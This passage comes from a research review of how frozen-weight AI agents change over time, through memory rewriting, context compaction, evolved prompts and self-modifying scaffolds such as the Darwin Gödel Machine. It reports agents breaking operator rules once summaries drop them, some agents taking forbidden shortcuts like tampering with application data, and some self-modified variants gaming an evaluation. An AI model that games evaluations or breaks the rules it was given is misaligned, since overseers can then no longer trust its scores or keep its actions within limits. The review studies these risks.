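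The result depends on learners having no other source of evidence. When the world also constrains what they learn, the end of the chain reflects both the world and the prior. Liu's agents each played a life themselves, which helps explain why their notes improved instead of reverting to guesses. Language models are also not exact Bayesian learners, so for them the theorem predicts a tendency rather than an exact value.

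Agents with the same frozen weights share something like a prior, so repeated rewriting should make their notes converge, which can limit drift. However, the notes move toward whatever is likely under the model, which may not be what an operator approved. Rewriting can erode a shop's unusual rule against refunds as easily as an unusual bad habit.

Perez and colleagues (2024) were early to apply this approach to language models, in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. Each model in a chain received a text and passed its own version to the next. They looked for attractors, stable forms toward which texts with different starting points converge. The models only had to retell the texts, not use them, so the chains can show whether content drifts but not whether a successor could still do a job.

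### Rules that disappear in compaction

Compaction, like Liu's notes, produces summaries written partly from earlier summaries, but it does so within a single agent's run. When the context nears its limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes this as Sₜ = C(Sₜ₋₁, Δₜ), where the new summary Sₜ depends only on the previous summary Sₜ₋₁ and the history Δₜ since then.

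*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent's rules survive compaction. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that broke the rule. The main run had 189 episodes in each of seven conditions. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes, with individual models ranging from 0 to 59 per cent. Agents that had never received the rule broke it 47 per cent of the time.

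The agents' behaviour changed because the rule was missing from some summaries. They never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38 per cent of the time when the summary left it out. Both figures include episodes in which an attacker interfered. Chen then gave one model a summary without the rule, and violations reached 60 per cent; adding the rule back to the same summary reduced them to zero. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with no violations when compaction kept the constraints and 87 per cent when it omitted them. That experiment used areas already known to produce many violations, so 87 per cent is not a typical rate.

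Chen's 30 per cent also comes from severe compression. In a separate test, the rule survived 88 per cent of the time with a 300-word budget and 23 per cent with a 15-word budget. The problem disappeared when Chen put the rule in the system prompt, which scaffolds usually keep word for word. The same rule in a memory entry led to 45 percentage points more violations after compaction.

Violations rose more for company rules, such as a spending limit (50 points), than for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database (6 points). Models often refuse to violate these norms even without instructions. So when the text of a rule is lost, behavior moves back toward what the model would have done without it, much as iterated learning would suggest.

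Chen tested a single compaction, whereas long tasks may involve dozens. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. If every compaction had dropped rules at the same rate as the first, almost none would have remained by the tenth, so a rule that gets into the first summary is less likely to be dropped at each later compaction than it was at the first. The later figures are harder to interpret because some models compacted far more often than others and may dominate them.

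The number of omitted rules also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

Task scores mostly held up despite this, because the agents could reread their own files, whereas the rules existed only in the context. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries omitted 6 per cent of users' instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work, and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The summaries are written to help an agent continue its task, and prohibitions contribute little to that.

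Summarizing an agent's history may do harm beyond losing facts. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, agents did worse after summarizing even though they could look up earlier observations again. Cutting off old history was competitive at moderate budgets, even though it discards more. One explanation is that a summary can mislead an agent about which step it has reached.

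### Four ways in which stored state decays

A perfectly preserved note can still lose its effect. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench that distinguishes four kinds of decay in agents with frozen weights:

- Compression: writing or rewriting the memory drops a fact.
- Interference: the fact is still there, but similar entries crowd it out.
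- Revision: the fact has changed, and the agent answers with the old version.
- Maintenance: a routine operation, such as replacing the model that looks after the memory, removes facts.

They ran ten memory systems through simulated histories, mostly of 50 sessions, and checked the answers against facts planted along the way. Three of the systems show the trade-offs when GPT-6 Luna runs them:

| Measure of decay | Raw text with a search step | Notes the model manages itself | Repeatedly consolidated memory |
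|---|---|---|---|
| Facts no longer in memory | 0% | 9% | 97% |
| Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 37 points | 3 points | 17 points |
| Changed facts answered with an old version | 54% | 6% | 4% |
| Extra facts missing after a change of model | 0 points | 18 points | −1 point |

The raw store copied everything without loss, but the agent increasingly gave wrong answers from it. In terms of heredity, transmission was perfect but expression got worse. The raw store also kept old versions searchable after a correction, so the next search could bring back a habit that an operator thought had been replaced.

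Fidelity also depends on which model writes the notes. Agents managing their own notes lost 76 per cent of facts with the older GPT-4o mini but 1 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. Better models may therefore make rewriting much more faithful, at least for facts stated outright. Liu found that stronger models still lost some of the knowledge that agents have to work out, but only in harder worlds.

### Copied mistakes

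A mistake that is already in memory can be copied quite faithfully, although the freezing argument implies that copying errors will eliminate harmful habits along with useful ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right. If the agent repeats a mistake this way and saves its new output, later tasks can copy the mistake from that output as well.

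The experimenters tested three agents, mostly on GPT-4o mini, an older model. The agent that answered questions about health records got 16.9 per cent right with a fixed set of 100 correct examples. When it saved everything it did, accuracy fell to 13.0 per cent. When it saved only correct outputs, accuracy rose to 38.9 per cent, though the experimenters needed the true answers to decide what to save. To check whether stored mistakes were responsible, they gave a driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct actions filled in. It immediately did better than the original agent, and the gap grew over time when the original agent saved everything.

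Mistakes may persist after the note that caused them is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes what an agent does, the agent stores a record of its actions, and a later summary of such records produces the same rule again. Deleting the rule does not remove these records. The process is close to iterated learning, since the new rule comes from the agent's earlier behavior rather than from the old rule's wording.

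Wang and colleagues' evidence for the full cycle is suggestive at best. Rules derived from the records of agents that had used a harmful-looking rule were more often harmful-looking themselves, by up to 55 percentage points, but harder tasks could have produced both the original and the derived rules, and the study could not rule this out. There is better evidence that keeping rules can hurt. In all four settings they compared, agents did 3 to 28 percentage points better when they wrote guidance for one task and then threw it away than when they stored it.

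### Which carriers copy well enough

People and programs normally copy skills, tools, scaffold code and instruction files as files, which preserves them well enough for changes to accumulate over any number of generations. An agent that edits one line leaves the others exactly as they were. If it instead regenerates the whole file at each update, every line can be altered or lost each time.

Memory stores that keep raw records can be copied exactly, but each record has less influence as similar ones are added. Learned changes can still accumulate if the search step keeps finding the right records. An exact copy of a retrieval index has the same problem, because it includes any entries that crowd out a useful note.

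Running summaries are the least reliable way to transmit learned changes. They can pass on simple conclusions for several generations, and Liu's chains improved with summaries alone, but they are bad at keeping a set of facts complete or preserving evidence that nobody has understood yet. An operator can avoid much of the loss by storing the record in a file and having agents write each summary from it, in which case successors mainly inherit the record.

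The claim that text is copied too inaccurately for changes to accumulate therefore applies mainly to agents that inherit only summaries of summaries. Even in those agents, poor copying protects against accumulated change less than it seems to, because some instructions are more likely to be lost than others. A refund agent's summary would probably keep "offer a refund early", which helps with the next customer, and drop "no refunds on goods the customer has signed for".

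## Evolving prompts and written playbooks on a fixed model

Exact copying preserves a good instruction file but doesn't improve it. According to the freezing argument, only training could reliably do that, because edits to text would have no consistent direction or would stop after a few obvious lessons. One early result fits this view. Automatic Prompt Engineer, a program that had a language model write instructions for a task and then reword the best of them, seemed to stop improving after three rounds, so its developers abandoned the repeated rewording. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, attributed this partly to a loss of variety among the candidates. Their own program maintained more variety, and in a typical run its prompts kept improving throughout.

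### Propose, evaluate and retain

These programs repeat three steps. A language model proposes a new version of a prompt. The program runs the fixed model with that prompt on practice tasks and scores the answers. It then uses a rule to choose which versions to keep as parents for the next round. The steps don't require access to the weights, so they also work on commercial models that outsiders can only send text to.

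*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with N prompts, some written by people and some by a model. In one version, a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, so prompts that score 80, 60 and 60 have chances of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The model combines two parents and alters the result. Once there are N new prompts, the program pools them with the N old ones and keeps the N best.

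The best score on the practice tasks can therefore never fall, even if most proposals are bad. The edits may well have no consistent direction, which is a premise of the freezing argument, but the prompts still improve as long as a few edits help.

How much evolution improves a prompt depends on the task. Guo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write prompt variants for Alpaca-7b, a small open model. On separating subjective from objective sentences, a hand-written prompt got 49.75 per cent right, about as good as guessing, and the best evolved prompt got 75.55 per cent. On one set of customer reviews, evolution didn't beat the hand-written prompt's 91.40 per cent.

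### Mutations written by a language model

Older evolutionary programs usually mutate a solution by changing its elements independently. Guo and colleagues point out that this ignores the connections between words that make a prompt coherent. Replacing a random word in "Offer a refund if the customer is upset" with another from the dictionary usually produces nonsense.

A language model mostly writes readable prompt variants, and it can use information that random mutation lacks. One of Promptbreeder's operations gives the model a worked solution that reached the right answer and has it infer the instruction behind it. Fernando and colleagues call this operation Lamarckian because it turns a successful solution into an instruction that later prompts can inherit.

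The model can also combine ideas from different prompts. Another version of EvoPrompt has it find where two prompts differ, change only those parts, and work them into the best prompt found so far. The parts the two prompts share stay unchanged because they probably helped both prompts survive.

But the model's biases also affect the prompts it proposes. When Fernando and colleagues showed it a list of prompts with their scores, it copied entries. When they sorted the list from worst to best, its new prompt was too similar to the last entry. They got more variety by falsely labeling the list as running from best to worst.

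These habits affect the result even when the scoring is perfect, because selection can only choose among variants the model proposes. Without any scoring, they would presumably pull the prompts toward what the model already tends to produce, as in the chains of learners that Griffiths and Kalish analyzed.

### Promptbreeder's evolving mutation prompts

Someone still has to tell the model how to change a prompt. EvoPrompt uses fixed instructions for this, while Promptbreeder evolves them too. If P is a task prompt, M an instruction for changing it and H an instruction for changing M, then:

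P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

The plus sign means the program joins the two texts before giving them to the model. One M is a request for the instruction "again in another way", without reusing any of its words. One H reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction".

Promptbreeder keeps 50 units, each normally made up of two task prompts and one mutation prompt. It pairs the units at random and scores both members of each pair on 100 practice questions. A mutated copy of the winner overwrites the loser. This produces 25 new units per generation, or 500 to 750 in a run of 20 to 30 generations.

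A mutation prompt spreads when the task prompts it helped produce win their contests, although it never answers a practice question itself. Selection therefore acts indirectly on how prompts change, and the update rule f becomes fₜ.

The results show that this process works, but not that it accelerates. Promptbreeder scored 83.9 per cent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 80.2 for a rival method that uses one fixed mutation prompt, and it raised accuracy on hate-speech classification from 80 to 89 per cent. Removing any of the self-referential parts lowered scores in nearly all cases, but the most useful part was the rewording of task prompts at the start, before any mutation prompt had evolved.

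The winning mathematics prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which would have been hard to predict. Selection can retain a variant that works without any explanation of why it works, either from people or from the model that wrote it.

### How GEPA learns from failures

In many of Promptbreeder's operations, the model rewrites a prompt without seeing what went wrong with it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the model a record of its failures first. Their program, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, improves systems that make one or more model calls, each with its own prompt. It works as follows:

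1. GEPA scores the starting system on a set of validation tasks and puts it in a pool of candidates.
2. It picks a candidate from the pool and one prompt within it. The prompts take turns.
3. It runs the candidate on three practice tasks and saves the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
4. A language model reads the prompt together with this record, reflects on what caused the successes and failures, and writes a replacement for that one prompt.
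5. The changed system repeats the three tasks. GEPA discards the change unless the average score improves.
6. A successful variant enters the pool along with a record of its parent, and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

GEPA repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has used up its budget of trials, then returns the candidate with the best validation average. A test on three tasks is noisy, so a variant can pass by luck. But the test uses few trials, and scoring on the larger validation set should identify most of the variants that passed by luck.

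The choice in step 2 matters more than one might expect. The obvious method is to always pick the candidate with the highest average, but GEPA picks from a Pareto set, which contains candidates that are the best at something. Suppose that the refund agent has four prompts with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Late package | Wrong size | Suspected fraud | Policy question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
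| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 25 | 75 | 62.5 |

D is not the best on any task, so GEPA drops it. B ties with A on late packages but is worse than A on the other three tasks, so GEPA drops it too. A leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and C the rest of the time. C has the worst average, but it is the only prompt that handles fraud well, and a descendant might combine its approach with A's.

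Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Picking from the Pareto set raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always picking the top candidate. In one search that always picked the top candidate, the program found a good variant at once and spent the rest of its budget failing to improve on it. Edits can therefore stall after a few obvious lessons, but better selection can greatly reduce this problem.

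### A search prompt before and after

One of the systems answers questions that require several Wikipedia articles. It searches once, summarizes what it found, then writes a second search query. The prompt that produces this second query started as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

GEPA's final prompt is more than a page long. It states that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, and that the second query should target what is still missing and "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question". It includes an example: if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. With GPT-4.1 mini, another small model, the system's score rose from 38 to 69 after GEPA revised its prompts.

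The comparison doesn't show how many steps it took to get there. Agrawal and colleagues traced a winning prompt back through its ancestors to the original for a different task, rewriting private requests so that an outside model can help without learning personal details. Each step added a more specific instruction suggested by earlier failures. The change was cumulative in the ordinary sense that later versions built on earlier ones.

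Evolved prompts can also improve a model other than the one they were evolved on. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B, used unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, raised its average by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with training. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has a model attempt the same task several times and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO had 24,000 trials on each benchmark. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on questions that neither method had seen:

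| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (private requests) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
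| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.62 points on average and GRPO gained 3.68, though GRPO did better on competition mathematics. GEPA used most of its trials to check candidate prompts. It learned from the rest, and needed between 79 and 737 of these learning trials to reach its best results.

I wouldn't conclude from this that rewriting prompts is generally better than training. GEPA uses written feedback, such as which documents a search missed, while GRPO uses only a numerical score, so GEPA learns more from each trial. In the main comparison, GRPO also trained only a small adapter, although the gap was similar on the one task where Agrawal and colleagues tried training the whole model. A larger budget or a stronger model might change the ranking.

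The exact ranking matters little to the freezing argument, however. In these experiments, a few hundred informed trials, with far larger corrections than training makes, did about as well as training or better on five of six benchmarks.

### Playbooks that grow item by item

GEPA can rewrite a prompt completely with little risk because it keeps the parent prompt. If the new version has lost something important, it will probably fail the test and the search can return to the parent, which an agent that overwrites its only copy can't do.

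Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, report an example of this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model keeps a file of useful strategies and rewrites the whole file as it learns. After 60 steps the file was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model shortened the file to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the agent achieved with no file. They call this context collapse. It is a single case, but it fits the losses from repeated summarizing that Liu measured.

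ACE edits a playbook of separate items and divides the work into three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from it. The Curator turns these lessons into short new items, and ordinary code adds them to the playbook without changing the wording of existing items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm, and a further step removes near-duplicates. One model can play all three roles, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in the main experiments.

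On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for things like email and files, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4. It still reached 57.2 when the Reflector was given no correct answers, only signals such as whether the agent's code ran. GEPA reached 46.4, though Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison and have an interest in its outcome.

Another test compared ACE with and without itemized editing on the easier part of AppWorld. The agent averaged 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 when the model rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3 when it added items. Itemized editing accounts for 13.4 of the 17 points gained. I think this is some of the clearest evidence that copying fidelity determines how much an agent can accumulate, because both versions used the same tasks and model.

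Zhang and colleagues argue that prompt optimizers have a "brevity bias" toward short, generic instructions. They cite work on software testing in which repeated optimization kept producing nearly the same bland sentence. But they concede that some tasks need only a concise instruction or a single rule.

ACE is less like natural selection than GEPA is. It maintains one playbook rather than a population, and it accepts new items without checking that they raise the score. It may remove a harmful item later, once the count against that item grows. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, this is mostly learning with some culling. ACE still accumulates changes over many tasks without any training.

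*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor that evolves both the context and the procedure for building it, much as Promptbreeder evolves its mutation prompts. The successor reportedly needed 4.8 times fewer trials than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy. This is a single improvement over one hand-designed procedure, far short of a process that keeps speeding itself up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, similarly concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

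### Dependence on the evaluator

In Promptbreeder, EvoPrompt, GEPA and ACE, people chose the tasks and how to score them. Promptbreeder also keeps the overall order of its prompts fixed and changes only their wording. These programs can therefore show cumulative improvement on a measured task without changing the weights, but they provide no evidence that an agent would keep changing in interesting or useful ways if nothing outside it judged the results.

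There is some evidence that it wouldn't. Zhang and colleagues had ACE learn as it labeled terms in financial reports. Accuracy rose from 70.7 to 76.7 per cent when ACE had access to the correct answers, but fell to 67.3 per cent when it didn't, because the playbook filled up with misleading lessons. On a second financial task, ACE improved even without the answers, so poor feedback doesn't always lower accuracy, but it makes improvement much less dependable.

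Occasional bad lessons did surprisingly little damage to ACE's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues replaced its Reflector with one instructed to give harmful advice, and varied how often they made the swap. Accuracy on the financial labeling task fell to 66.7 per cent when every update was harmful, but was 76.1 per cent when one in five was, close to the 78.3 per cent ACE reached without sabotage. This is reassuring about accuracy but perhaps less so about conduct, since a playbook could contain quite a few undesirable items before the score fell noticeably.

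An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the sign of GEPA's score and left the rest of the loop unchanged, so that it searched for prompts that stated the task correctly but made a model do worse. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

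Less obvious errors are more likely in practice. Chen and colleagues argue that an update's local success is evidence that it is useful but isn't enough to permit broader reuse, and that selection can retain unsafe updates if the score omits a relevant constraint. They present this as a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety necessarily conflict.

Deployed agents usually have some evaluator, such as customer ratings, software tests or sales figures, and buyers do some of the selecting themselves. If someone ran GEPA on the refund agent with customer ratings as the score, it would probably keep "Offer a refund early" and every rewording that made refunds more likely, and it could do so within a few hundred conversations.

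## Evolving an agent's own code on a fixed model

GEPA and ACE improve an agent by changing the text its model reads. Agents can also rewrite the scaffold, which is the program around the model. If only training could accumulate and select improvements, repeated edits to this code should produce either no consistent improvement or improvement that soon stalls.

### Searching over programs instead of text

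The line "Offer a refund early" makes a refund more likely, but the model can still decide against one. If the agent instead adds code that issues a refund whenever a message contains the word "late", the money goes out before the model has read the message.

Code can also repeat a step until a test passes, call the model five times and keep the best answer, add a tool, or change which notes the agent saves. A prompt can request some of these things but can't guarantee them. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents rewriting source code as a step beyond agents that evolve only text, such as skill files.

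Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, evolved a coding agent's scaffold and tested which parts accounted for the improvement. They traced it to the tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) rather than to the system prompt.

The program can also include the code that makes the next change. An agent that improves its editing tool uses the better tool for every later edit. Promptbreeder's mutation prompts had a similar role, but they could only change the wording of a request to the model.

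However, a small mistake can stop code from running at all, as happened in Hintze's experiment, so a search over programs has to detect and discard broken variants.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In an early version of this search, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had a language model read an archive of earlier agents, describe a new one and write it as a single function. The model checked twice that the idea was new. The program then tested the agent on validation tasks, with up to five attempts to repair errors. The agents improved, but the model's procedure for designing them stayed the same.

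Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had each agent rewrite itself instead. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change. It works as follows:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent. In the main experiment this agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files.
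2. The program picks a parent from the archive.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and writes a request for one general improvement.
4. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140.
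6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The program repeated steps 2 to 6 until it had produced 80 new agents. About half of them could still edit code.

The choice of parent in step 2 favors agents that score well and have few children. Each agent's chance is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. Take three invented agents. One solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has no children, so its weight is 0.5. Another solves 50 per cent but has four children, which reduces its weight to 0.1. The third solves 20 per cent, has no children and gets a weight of 0.047. The program would pick them about 77, 15 and 7 per cent of the time, so even the weak agent might leave descendants.

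The DGM meets the three conditions for natural selection more fully than ACE does. Its agents differ, each child inherits all of its parent's code except what the edit changes, and better agents tend to have more children.

### What the archive and self-modification contribute

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. A separate run on Polyglot, with o3-mini doing the exercises, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

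The best SWE-bench agent could view and replace individual lines instead of whole files. It retried when its solution was empty or changed only the test files, and used a model to choose among several attempts.

The experimenters then removed parts of the process. The Polyglot scores below come from a subset of the benchmark, so they differ from the full-set scores.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
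|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: each agent builds on the latest working one | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, a bad edit hampered every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. The archive let the program return to an older agent or continue from a mediocre one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

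Self-modification mattered less, since a designer that never improved still took the agents from 20 to 39 per cent before progress tapered off, which is 19 of the 30 points the full DGM gained. Higher spending may also explain part of the remaining 11 points. The full DGM cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without an archive and the version without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the SWE-bench results come from a single run.

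The changes also helped on tasks that weren't used to select them. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The best agent from another run, which used only Python exercises, did about as well in other languages as an agent that had evolved on all of them.

Transfer to other models was less consistent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, a larger gain than on the original model. But the code evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude's Polyglot score by only 1.2 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, though the smaller gain seems to be weak evidence.

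They inspected the agents' changes for the coding benchmarks and found no hard-coded answers, but they report that some variants in a side experiment on hallucination gamed the evaluation.

### Sharing discoveries between lineages

In the DGM, an agent can't use a tool that another lineage has invented. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let lineages share what they had learned. Their program picks two parents at a time, favoring agents that score well and solve unusual combinations of tasks. Each parent receives a record of both parents' code changes and of an attempt each made at an unsolved task, including the result. Each then edits its own code. In biological terms, this adds horizontal inheritance to vertical inheritance.

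The best agent from the sharing method scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7 per cent for a version of the DGM that produced the same number of agents. It also had eight of the nine useful tool functions that the experimenters identified in the runs. The best DGM agent had five, although other DGM lineages had explored the four it lacked.

Scores in the sharing run rose from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent, but not on a fixed model. Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. They made the same switch at the same stage for the DGM, so the two methods can still be compared fairly.

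Sharing also sped up repairs. When the experimenters put a bug into one agent's code, a pair that included an agent without the bug fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average, while an agent working alone needed 5.

### Adding abilities without losing old ones

A DGM agent that learns to solve new tasks may lose the ability to solve old ones and still join the archive. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, made it harder for such agents to influence the search. Their program evolves the scaffold of Monet, an agent owned by the software company Salesforce. For each task t, it subtracts the parent's success rate from the child's to get a change Δₜ. It then calculates the net gain g and the total loss R:

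g = Σ Δₜ

R = Σ max(0, −Δₜ)

A child qualifies if g is above zero and R is at most a small tolerance δ. Suppose a child's success rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent on one task and falls from 80 to 60 per cent on another. Then g is 0.4 and R is 0.2, so the child qualifies if δ is 0.2 but not if δ is 0.1.

A model reads the evidence and decides whether to promote the child. The program then retests a promoted child, including on tasks its lineage could already solve, before the child can influence the search. This makes it harder for a variant to advance by luck. Failed variants stay in the archive because an edit in one of them might be useful in combination with another.

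The rule limits losses but doesn't prevent them. DarwinX raised Monet's score from 75.5 to 83.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the fixed model. Of the 88 tasks that could be compared, 36 improved, 43 stayed the same and 9 got worse.

The largest gain came on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of browser tasks in applications such as email and invoicing. Monet evolved on 300 synthetic tasks judged by a language model. On 1,260 different tasks with automatic checks, its score rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 unchanged. A task counted as failed if the agent took a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with the application's data. Such shortcuts became much rarer during evolution, though Zhang, Dai and colleagues concede that separate safeguards may have contributed.

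Monet, however, started as a coding agent and was poor at using a browser. The same model, GPT-5.5, already scored 86.1 per cent with an existing scaffold, Browser Use. Most of Monet's 49.5-point gain therefore brought it level with Browser Use, and about 7 points went beyond that.

Another test shows how far a search can overfit. On TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, Monet's training score rose from 50.5 to 100 per cent. On 41 tasks left out of training, the number it solved rose only from 25 to 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

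The experimenters also ran the scaffold that evolved on Terminal-Bench on SWE-bench Verified, without changing it. With Claude Opus 4.8 it solved 84.2 per cent of the tasks, against 80.8 per cent for a reference scaffold designed for fixing code. This suggests that the scaffold's methods are useful beyond Terminal-Bench. But the reference was a different scaffold, not the unevolved Monet, so the comparison doesn't measure how much evolution improved the score.

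DarwinX also had mixed results from combining lineages. On TerminalWorld, a merged scaffold solved 28 of the 41 tasks, while four specialist variants each solved 24 to 27. On WebArena-Infinity, the program rejected every merge, and all the improvement came from a single line of descent. Weng and colleagues' method may work more reliably because each agent adapts what it learns from another to its own code, whereas DarwinX merges the edits and requires the result to keep both parents' successes.

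### When the improver can change

Part of the DGM's improvement process is fixed. People wrote the instructions o1 follows to diagnose a failure, and these instructions suit coding agents. Getting better at coding may help an agent edit itself, but getting better at judging research papers probably won't.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits into one program, which could rewrite any part of itself. They ran it on two jobs at once. One was predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and the other was writing reward functions, which score a simulated robot's movements so that it can learn from them. They ran each method five times and report median scores on new test tasks:

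| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver with an archive | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver with an archive | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Editable improver without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zero scores exaggerate the improvement in judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them. Still, the fixed improver usually failed to correct even the formatting in 100 rounds. The editable improver did at least as well as the instructions that people had adapted, though its lead wasn't statistically significant.

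Some of the changes the program made to itself, such as adding a persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions, helped with later improvement in general. To test whether such changes were useful on other tasks, the experimenters took improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver's median gain after 50 rounds was zero. The evolved improvers produced substantially better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than the task agent that accompanied it.

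This is better evidence of improvement in the update rule than Promptbreeder provided, because the evolved improver worked on a new kind of task. It doesn't show that progress is self-accelerating or unbounded, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say themselves. The program couldn't control the tests or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. On coding, where the original DGM already worked well, their system did about as well.

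### Better use of the same model

Evolved scaffolds have mostly caught up with good human-built ones. The DGM's best agent scored 50.0 per cent on a set of SWE-bench tasks where OpenHands, an open-source agent using the same model, scored 51.0. On Terminal-Bench, the evolved Monet scored 83.2 per cent with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's Codex scored 83.1 with the same model at a higher effort setting. The large percentage gains therefore depend partly on starting from a weak scaffold.

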